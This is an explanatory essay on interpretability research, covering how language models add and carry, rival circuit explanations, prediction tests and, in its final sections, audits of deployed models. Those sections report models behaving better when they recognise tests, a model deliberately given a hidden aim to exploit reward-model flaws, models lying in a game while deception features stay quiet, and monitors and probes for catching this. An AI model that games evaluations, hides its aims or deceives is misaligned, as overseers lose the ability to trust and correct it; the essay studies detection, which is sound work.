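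When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel pathways, neither of which carries a 1. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they give the number near 92 that ends in 5, which is 95.

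Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so this method works as long as the estimate is within five of the true sum. That is easy enough for two-digit numbers. For six-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within five, so the model would need either a far more precise estimate or more pathways for the middle digits. The explanation of 36 + 59 doesn't cover six-digit sums.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced this calculation too and found the same features as before. The tracing captures only part of the model, so a carrying process could exist elsewhere, but the results show no sign of one. The familiar textbook method gives the right sum, but the model apparently didn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by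 imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to calculate separately.

The researchers' two-pathway explanation of addition is right but partial. There is unusually good evidence that it applies beyond plain sums. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was active too in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to supply the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year to 1998. Few testers would think to check a model's addition with academic citations. How the model determines that these texts call for addition is still unexplained.

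In another example, the model uses both a recognised mechanism and a shortcut. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers Austin, partly by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the middle step matters. But features for Dallas also promote Austin directly, possibly because the model has memorised that the two words go together. Someone who found only the two-step route might expect the model to answer equally well about cities that rarely appear in its training data, for which it may have no shortcut.

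Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Looking one column ahead

Other language models do seem to carry when they add, but only over a short distance. People learn in school to add from right to left, but language models write their answers from left to right, so a model needs to know whether a carry is coming before it writes the first digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one column ahead for a carry.

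In 147 + 293, the tens column alone determines the carry into the hundreds column. The tens digits total 13, so a 1 carries and the first digit of the answer is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits total 9, so a 1 carries to the hundreds only if the units column also produces a carry. It does, because 7 + 5 is 12, but a model that works out the carry from the tens column alone can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

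Two random digits total nine in 10% of cases, so a model that guesses in those cases should get the first digit right about 95% of the time. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for instance, the tens column totals 28, and the hundreds column may receive 2 or 3. The tens column leaves the carry uncertain in 30% of cases, so expected accuracy falls to 85%. Baeumel and colleagues give higher figures, 97.4% and 87.8%, because they treat every possible column total as equally likely.

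Baeumel and colleagues tested the heuristic on sums chosen to be easy or hard for a model that looks one column ahead. Mistral-7B got 99% to 100% of the easy ones right. When the tens column totalled nine, it got 77% right if a carry arrived from the units and 71% if none did. The heuristic correctly identifies the hard sums but predicts about 50% accuracy on them, so Mistral must have some information from columns further right. Gemma 2 9B, another small model, got the first digit right on 98.8% of ordinary sums of two numbers, which is also higher than the heuristic predicts. With eight or more numbers, the models did worse than predicted, and the researchers suspect that such sums are rare in training data.

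They also found the carry in Gemma 2 9B. They copied the activity of neurons associated with the tens column from 347 + 482, which carries from the tens to the hundreds, into 347 + 231, which does not. In such tests, the probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. Patching the carry detector in the adding program gave the same kind of evidence. Researchers who stopped there could truthfully report that the model carries, and might then expect it to have no trouble with 147 + 255.

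In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested carries that have to cross several columns. The table shows how often Mistral-7B was right on these sums, and on sums where the columns also totalled nine but no carry arrived.

| Length of chain | Carry arrives | No carry arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 column | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| 4 columns | 30.0% | 80.2% |
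| 6 columns | 20.3% | 67.2% |
| 10 columns | 17.9% | 23.3% |

The mechanism is easy to recognise when a carry comes from the next column. Two attention heads attend to both digits in that column, and their attention shifts one column to the right each time the model writes a digit. Disabling them at those digits cut accuracy from 99.2% to 34.8%, while disabling random heads in the same layer barely changed it. On longer carry chains, the heads' attention spreads unevenly over the digits. Wang and colleagues strengthened the heads' attention to the digits where the carry began, but this raised accuracy on four-column chains only from 30.0% to 41.8%, so misdirected attention was not the whole problem.

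This explanation is correct only within a range, and longer sums fall outside it more often. Wang and colleagues found a chain longer than one column in about 17% of random three-digit sums, 56% of ten-digit sums and 86% of twenty-digit sums. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models, but their attention patterns show how a mechanism can look complete on short inputs and disappear on long ones.

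### A sum that random tests would miss

In a five-digit sum, the longest possible carry starts in the units and passes through every other column, as in 55555 + 44445 = 100000. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* that this happens in 0.002% of sums. Counting pairs of random digits gives about 0.0045%, or 1 in 22,000. Even at the higher rate, a test of 1,000 random sums would have about a 96% chance of including none.

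An earlier single-layer transformer added five-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and researchers had worked out an algorithm to explain how it did this, which included carrying. But the model could pass a carry across only two columns, so it failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222.

Quirke and colleagues wanted a model without such gaps. They trained a transformer with two layers and included extra examples of rare carries. Their first two ideas about its algorithm failed when they tested them, so those explanations were wrong. The one that survived sorts each column into one of three types:

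- The digits total ten or more, so the column sends a carry.
- They total nine, so it sends a carry only if it receives one.
- They total eight or less, so it sends none.

The model combines these results from all the columns before it writes the first digit. People who have tried adding from left to right in their head may recognise the method. Quirke and colleagues trained seven more models with different settings, including some for ten-digit numbers, and found the same algorithm in all of them. All were at least 99.9999% accurate.

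This is a strong case for trusting a model whose mechanism people understand, but not because the mechanism looks familiar. Addition has exact rules, so Quirke and colleagues could list every way a carry can travel, train on the rare ones and test each of them. No such list exists for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

### Adding on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. This resembles the angle method that Nanda and colleagues found in their network for addition on a loop. The interpretability company Goodfire found a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, described in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model represents a number as a position on each of several circles and adds the positions on each circle separately.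 For example, 17 is at 1 on a circle of two positions, because it is odd, at 2 on a circle of five, and at 7 on a circle of ten.

The model uses the same mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result to February. Most people would probably count through the months or picture a calendar, so the mechanism is familiar mainly to researchers who have seen it in other networks. Goodfire says its team would not have found it without the earlier work on those networks. Knowing one mechanism therefore helps researchers find others like it, but may make them more likely to overlook a mechanism that resembles nothing they know.

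The team had to increase the circles' activity to many times its natural strength to show that they affect the answer, so it calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". Activity that strong could affect the output through pathways that do little in normal use, as in the patching experiments that Makelov and colleagues criticised.

Researchers have described addition in language models as a size estimate combined with an exact last digit, as a carry from the next column, and as movement around circles. These descriptions may be compatible, since a position on a circle of ten is another way to represent a last digit. They also come from different models and sums of different lengths. But someone relying on the first would test sums where the estimate is too rough, while someone relying on the second would test columns that total nine. Without a comparison on the same model and sums, it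 is hard to say how much each description leaves out.

### Rival explanations of the same small networks

Explanations can also conflict when they cover the same networks and the same task. There are 120 ways to reorder five items, and doing one reordering after another always gives the same result as some single reordering. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way, and can be undone, a group. Small networks can learn group multiplication, which here means giving the right result for all 14,400 ordered pairs of reorderings.

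Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use matrices, which are grids of numbers that can represent rotations and other transformations. On their account, a network converts each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and picks the answer that best matches the product. They had four kinds of evidence:

- The network's outputs followed patterns that the algorithm predicts. Two of these patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs.
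- The parts of the network that read the inputs and produce the outputs looked like tables for converting reorderings to and from matrices.
- The activity of the neurons in between seemed to contain the product of the two matrices.
- Removing the parts that the algorithm needs ruined performance, while removing the rest did no harm and often helped.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) copied this set-up and reached a different conclusion. It argues that the network works by elimination. Each neuron deals with a set of reorderings that share a feature, such as putting a particular item in a particular place, and is active when the answer is definitely not in that set. Once enough sets are ruled out, only one answer remains.

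They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits elimination just as well. For example, the predicted patterns in the outputs would also appear if the network were counting how many sets two reorderings share. They could not find the conversion tables or the matrix multiplication, except in one very simple case where each matrix is a single number. In their own interventions, reversing the sign of the activity from one input reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing it for both inputs left accuracy at 100%, as their account predicts.

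Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both explanations described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that elimination could not explain, and the results supported the same conclusion. Passing the interventions was therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them could have counted against it.

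Wu and colleagues combined the two accounts into a fuller one and tested it by trying to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 trained networks. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The elimination account alone gave no guarantee for any network, although this may partly reflect how they translated it into a proof. They say they understand only about half the networks, and in many of the others they found specific departures from their account. Their explanation is limited to certain networks, rather than to certain inputs.

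A recent proof supports what the explanations have in common. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simplified networks that train on every possible pair. They proved that each neuron almost certainly settles on one of the group's irreducible representations, which are its basic mathematical components. They also explain how the neurons jointly produce the answer for groups where order makes no difference, such as addition on a loop. For groups where order matters, such as the reorderings of five items, the proof covers what each neuron learns but not the whole mechanism.

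Even a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points used different components and learned them in a different order. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) poses a problem for mathematicians of determining which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

The networks gave the right answers throughout, which Wu and colleagues could confirm by running a network on all 14,400 pairs in about two seconds. A mistaken explanation of a model is therefore not a sign that the model is unreliable. But a researcher who trusted one of these networks because it seemed to multiply matrices would have been right about its behaviour for the wrong reason, and would have had little basis for trusting a network on a task too large to check this way.

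### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that researchers can read and edit, so it's natural to conclude that the model tracks the game as a player would.

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), an interim report by another group of researchers, examined how the model works out where the pieces are. A human player needs only one rule, which applies everywhere on the board: a new piece flips any unbroken line of the opponent's pieces between it and another piece of the same colour. The model seems to use many separate rules of thumb, each for a small area. One neuron, for instance, helps to update a few squares in a single row after a move at the end of that row, and its rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere. The researchers could not rule out that the model has also learned a general algorithm, but their best guess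 was that it has only the rules of thumb.

The model represents the board and uses that representation, at least until late in the game, but it probably doesn't apply the rule of the game to the board. A player who knows the rule can handle a position that has never occurred before, but a model with hundreds of local rules may lack the one that a rare position needs. The board representation looks the same in both cases, so recognising it doesn't tell a researcher which kind of system the model is.

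### How researchers chose these cases

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for recognised mechanisms, because they aren't a representative sample. Researchers look for circuits where they expect to succeed, on tasks with clear answers or in networks small enough to study completely. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and a biased sample. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how often the insights were correct. They also warn that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

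Follow-up studies have the opposite bias, which makes recognised mechanisms look less dependable than they are. Nainani and colleagues wrote sentences to break the three-step algorithm, and Baeumel and colleagues and Wang and colleagues built sets of sums around difficult carries. Researchers are also more likely to re-examine a circuit if it is famous or if they doubt the explanation, and a paper that only confirms an earlier result is harder to publish. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

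To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of published circuits and choose in advance the new inputs for testing each explanation. The choice of inputs could determine the result. For example, the explanation of how Mistral-7B carries from the next column would do well on random three-digit sums and badly on random twenty-digit ones.

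## Prediction tests: forecasting behaviour on new inputs

Follow-up studies of famous circuits show how explanations can fail, but they don't measure how well explanations usually predict a model's behaviour. A more direct test is to examine a model's internals on familiar inputs, forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and check the forecast. Biderman and colleagues argue that an interpretation of a real mechanism should pass such tests when the new inputs preserve the mechanism but break any competing shortcuts. Researchers have only begun to run these tests, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on new kinds of input as a significant challenge for interpretability.

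### Two rules that fit the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- Under the nesting rule, the numbers must match and, reading from the left, the closing parentheses must never outnumber the opening ones. People use this rule when they check the brackets in a sum.

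| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Familiar |
| `()))` | False | False | Familiar |
| `())(` | True | False | New |
| `)(()` | True | False | New |

Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and the rest satisfied neither, so a network could label them all correctly with either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on similar strings outside the training data. Li and colleagues then gave the networks 1,000 new strings on which the rules disagree. A network should label all of these true if it counts and false if it checks nesting.

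Sixty-six networks labelled every new string true. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, but only three labelled all of them false, and many networks fell in between. Networks with the same design and training settings sometimes differed by more than 90 percentage points, just because they started from different random numbers or saw the training data in a different order. These differences did not show up in their answers to familiar strings.

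### The attention pattern that tracks nesting

Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last character, so Li and colleagues measured how much each head attends from that marker to every character. In `()))`, the third and fourth characters break the nesting rule because closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at those points. A head tracks nesting on this string if it attends more to both of these characters than to either of the others, or less to both. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it separates the characters this way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both characters that break the rule and characters that don't.

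Networks that showed a hierarchical head on familiar strings were predicted to follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings false, as predicted. But 32% of the networks that labelled most of the new strings false had no such head.

The 96% figure overstates how informative the head was. Hardly any two-layer networks leaned strongly towards counting, so predicting nesting for all of them would have worked well without looking inside. To allow for this, Li and colleagues compared the head with a prediction based only on each network's depth, width and weight decay. The table gives AUC-ROC scores for networks not used to fit the predictions.

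| Evidence | Settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the researchers already knew how similar networks behaved, the training settings predicted behaviour better than the head did. For an unfamiliar type of network, the settings did little better than chance and the head was more useful, though only moderately reliable. The attention statistics measure things such as how much attention goes to the end of the string, which have no obvious connection with nesting. They still did slightly better than the head, so having a recognisable pattern was no advantage in this test.

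### Heads that worked against the rule

Hierarchical heads might predict nesting because they apply the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier characters, which removes the attention pattern and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They distinguished two kinds of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the characters that break the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last character breaks the rule, and otherwise attend to the characters that obey it. On `()))`, both kinds attend to the third and fourth characters. On the new string `())(`, a violation-detecting head attends to the third character and a sign-matching head attends to the other three.

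Networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often after the change, as expected. But networks whose heads were sign-matching on new strings followed it more often, so the attention that predicted they would follow the rule had been suppressing it. Changing one head at a time gave the same result. Li and colleagues suspect that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on new strings.

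Nobody could have identified the suppressing heads from familiar strings alone. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% consistently attended to violations on new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the pattern tended to weaken nesting for both kinds. The two kinds showed opposite effects only when the researchers sorted them by behaviour on new strings.

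Ablation, the usual test, would also have misled a researcher who ran it on familiar strings, by suggesting that these attention patterns hardly mattered. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, although it often had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable on new ones. Another reason may be that counting is enough to label every familiar string correctly, so a network could lose its ability to check nesting without making more mistakes on them.

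### A shortcut that appeared only on new strings

Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They labelled each string by its first character, true for an opening parenthesis and false for a closing one. These labels agreed with the nesting rule about 55% of the time, because about 55% of the new strings began with a closing parenthesis.

The same shortcut would have been right on only about 75% of familiar strings, since it labels all the true ones correctly but only half of the false ones. The 18 networks scored at least 99% on these strings, so they must have used a better method. They relied on the shortcut only for strings unlike any in their training data.

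Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early training, when judging by the first character was better than guessing. The network later learned a better method and suppressed the shortcut on familiar strings, but nothing in training taught it to do so on other strings. They did not find the leftover circuit, but two observations support the idea. Other single-layer networks seemed to use the shortcut for a while before they settled on counting. Also, the 18 networks were all among the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay, the penalty that also removed memorised answers from Nanda and colleagues' network. Every single-layer network trained with weight decay followed the counting rule.

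The shortcut is a real example of the problem posed by the adding program's second routine, because a researcher could accurately describe how a network handles familiar strings and still be wrong about new ones. For single-layer networks, knowing whether training included weight decay would have been a better safeguard than recognising the method.

### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters each. The models turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. In training, the first auxiliary was always the one in the main clause, so the models could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary.

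The rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The researchers found 59 models with an early attention head that attends strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

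They report that 76% of the models with this head favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, and that 85% of the models favouring that rule had the head. These percentages imply the following counts.

| | Favoured the main-clause rule | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Does not have it | 8 | 12 |

We can apply Bayes' rule to these counts. Before looking inside a model, someone who knew how common the main-clause rule was would be 67% confident that the model followed it. Finding the head raises this to 76%, and failing to find it lowers it to 40%. Finding the head multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 because it appears in 85% of the models that follow the rule but also in 54% of those that don't.

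Removing the attention pattern changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and didn't change it at all on familiar ones. The head was a weak sign that a model applied the grammatical rule, and there is no evidence that the models needed it to do so.

### Predicting which answers are right

Huang and colleagues tested predictions about individual answers from one larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As in their price example, they copied the relevant activity into other runs to check whether each answer came through a known mechanism. They compared this check with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its output) and with a probe trained to recognise right answers from activity at the end of the prompt.

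On ordinary price questions, the probe did best, with an AUC-ROC of 0.96 to the mechanism check's 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and the check only to 0.86. The table shows one change for each of the five tasks, using the best-scoring version of the confidence measure.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe | Check on the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
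| Choosing a name, with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, with longer input | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Huang and colleagues tried ten changes, and the check on the mechanism did best on eight. It did especially well on names, where researchers had already traced much of the indirect-object circuit. Its lead was much smaller on exam questions. These cover many subjects and have little in common except their format, so the known mechanism explains less of how the model answers them. The method may therefore be least useful for complicated tasks, where people have the greatest need for it.

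Changing some of the activity in early layers strongly affected the model's answer, but that activity was a poor guide to whether the model answered unfamiliar questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes this information easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. An auditor who found that a necessary early step worked properly would learn little about the later steps.

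Features can also fail to activate on new inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined probes built from sparse autoencoder features. One probe, for text about living rooms, used a feature that activated on the English phrase "living room" but not on its French translation. Removing features that seemed to reflect coincidences in the training data improved the probes only modestly, so most of the failures had some other cause.

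*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) instead measures whether a model uses the same circuit across different versions of a task. This consistency helped predict how well models handled longer problems and new combinations of familiar parts. The measurement doesn't require anyone to recognise what the circuit does.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a harder version of this task. Entrants must predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes, for instance when a triangle has different side lengths. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10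 percentage points, so the probe may have been no better than chance. The Fields Model Initiative set a submission deadline of 25 October 2026 and scheduled a workshop for 11 December.

### A failure predicted from the mechanism

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism to predict a specific mistake. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model estimates how many characters the current line contains, compares this with the length of earlier lines, and determines whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend to the previous line break, where the count starts.

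The researchers then found that in records of changes to computer code, these heads sometimes attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section, instead of to the previous line break. This suggested that "@@" might have the same effect in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into a prose passage without changing the length of the line, the heads did attend to it, and the model no longer correctly predicted the line break.

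The researchers inserted 180 other pairs of characters in the same places to test whether any odd insertion would disrupt the model's prediction of a line break. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the model's top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply came mostly from code, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to affect the prediction more. Inserting "@@" also disrupted the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

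This is strong evidence that understanding a mechanism can reveal failures that ordinary testing would miss, since few testers would think to put "@@" into a paragraph of prose. But the familiar description, that the model counts characters, would have given the wrong prediction, because the line was the same length as before and a person counting characters would not start again at an unusual symbol. The successful prediction depended on knowing how the heads find the start of a line and on having observed them outside the original task. It also concerns only one weakness, which the researchers went looking for, so it doesn't show how many others they missed.

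### Why the studies differ on causal evidence

Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role gave the best predictions, while Li and colleagues found that heads could be used to predict a rule even when they didn't help carry it out. These results are compatible because the two groups were predicting different things.

Li and colleagues compared many networks that differed mainly in their settings and random starting points. Across such a population, a side effect can predict behaviour as well as a cause can. They compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, although the hair itself has no effect on pain. The link is useful because researchers have observed it in many people.

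Huang and colleagues wanted to know which of a single model's answers were right. Activity that is only correlated with right answers on familiar questions may stop being so when the wording changes, as happened with the probe on prices in another currency. Activity that the model uses to reach its answer is more likely to remain correlated with that answer. Huang and colleagues also examined the model as it processed each new question, whereas the predictions about parentheses used only familiar strings.

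An auditor's position is closer to that of Huang and colleagues. Nobody can train 270 copies of a large commercial model to find out which internal patterns go with which behaviour, so an auditor will rarely know whether a side effect reliably predicts behaviour. Causal evidence is therefore safer, provided it comes from inputs like those the auditor is worried about. The parentheses experiment shows that an ablation on familiar inputs may reveal little about new ones. It also shows that a successful forecast doesn't prove the explanation behind it, since someone who believed that sign-matching heads carried out the nesting rule would have made good predictions for the wrong reason.

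### From wrong answers to harmful ones

It is uncertain how far these results apply to harmful behaviour in large models. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could write strings for which the rules gave different answers, but nobody has a complete list of the rules a chatbot might follow when given an unusual request. Li and colleagues also expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models, which would make similar signs harder to find.

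Correctness is also different from safety. The mechanism check assumes that an answer is probably right if the model produced it through the usual process, but a model can use a reliable process to give accurate instructions for something dangerous. Harmful answers may also be rare, whereas Huang and colleagues tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a method catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers will be harmful.

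The closest test of harmful behaviour concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. A popular explanation is that the model has adopted an evil persona. This mechanism is familiar because people know what it is to play a villain, and it suggests that the model will be harmful whatever the topic.

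Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Before giving each model harmful training, they measured how closely its activity on each of 822 prompts resembled its activity on the training examples. The closer the resemblance, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. When the researchers simply instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, although it varied widely between models.

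The −0.73 figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, in whichever layer gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Distance also did not predict how harmfulness changed when the researchers reworded a prompt or added random characters to the end, although these edits could change the answers a great deal. A direction in the models' activity fitted to harmfulness scores did better, but the researchers needed the trained model's answers to many prompts to find it.

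The persona explanation still has some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. Increased activity in a feature like this could be a sign that training has changed a model, even if it doesn't help predict which prompts will produce harmful answers.

Evidence from one copy of a model may not apply to another copy trained on different data. Li, Dai and colleagues trained one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. They found a direction associated with misaligned answers in each copy. Removing the medical copy's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from the medical copy raised the rate to 15.28%.

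Without reliable forecasts, another option is to monitor a model in use and flag inputs that produce unusual internal activity. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective for every model and task. The researchers think the detectors will probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

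## Audits of deployed models: what internal evidence has been used to claim

Before releasing a model, AI developers audit it for unintended aims or habits, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They do this without waiting for reliable forecasts of how it will behave. Most of their evidence comes from what the model writes and does, but some now comes from its internal activity. So far, internal evidence has been more useful for revealing particular problems than for showing that a model has none.

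### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opens his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by citing this work as an influence on his team.

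The experiment showed only whether the good results depended on the model recognising the test. For this, the researchers needed to know what happened when they suppressed certain patterns, but not how the model decides what to do.

Anthropic used a newer tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One copy of the model describes a piece of internal activity in ordinary English. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

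During the audit, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was in a test but did not say so, even in its written reasoning. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though the finding doesn't suggest that the model had a harmful aim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could come to use an ordinary phrase as a code for something else, and the reconstruction would still be good. They therefore checked their audit examples with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Those checks are much better evidence than the descriptions alone, which would read like plausible thoughts even if they were inaccurate.

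### A search for a planted aim

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so it's hard to know what an audit has missed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was deliberately given a known problem. Developers often train models with a reward model, a separate system that scores answers. The researchers trained their model on documents about flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It learned to do whatever would score highly with a reward model that had the described flaws, including things the researchers had never rewarded.

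Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim using sparse autoencoder features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the exercise as a success for interpretability tools. But the fourth team, which failed, lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. One team's failure is also weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

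Later benchmarks use AI agents as the auditors, so researchers can repeat an investigation many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with their description tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than the tested alternatives did. The agents could succeed without the model's training data, which suggests that internal access can be valuable by itself.

*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. An agent investigating these models did best with tools that sent them a wide variety of prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well alone did not make the agent more successful. A good tool is not enough, because an auditor also has to choose where to apply it and recognise an important result.

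In all these exercises, researchers had planted the problem. An aim that emerged by accident during ordinary training might be harder to find or look different inside the model. The four-team exercise also included no normal model for comparison, so it can't show how often the teams would have wrongly concluded that a model had a hidden aim.

### When a deception feature stays quiet

An auditor may be reassured when a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" stays inactive. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested such features by having models play a game in which lying helped them win. Models from every family tested lied, but features automatically labelled "deception" were rarely active when the models lied. Adjusting more than 100 deception-related features did not stop the lying.

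This may be because labels describe the text on which a feature is most active. A feature that responds to stories about fraud may be active when the model processes such a story honestly, and inactive when the model lies without representing deception as a topic. Even a feature with the right meaning may not respond consistently, since small changes in wording can replace many of the most active features.

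In another test in *The Secret Agenda*, about insider trading, patterns across unlabelled features did separate deceptive answers from compliant ones. The model's activity therefore contained information about deception that people would not have found by looking for features labelled with that word.

Probes trained on examples of honesty and deception have done better. Seth and Sankarapu cite *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which probes scored an AUC-ROC of 0.96 to 0.999 in realistic tests of concealment. They caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The paper still describes this performance as insufficient for a robust defence.

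The value of an inactive signal as evidence depends on how often the signal is active when the model deceives. In this example, an auditor initially puts the chance that an answer is deceptive at 10%. The figures for the feature and for the unfamiliar situation are invented.

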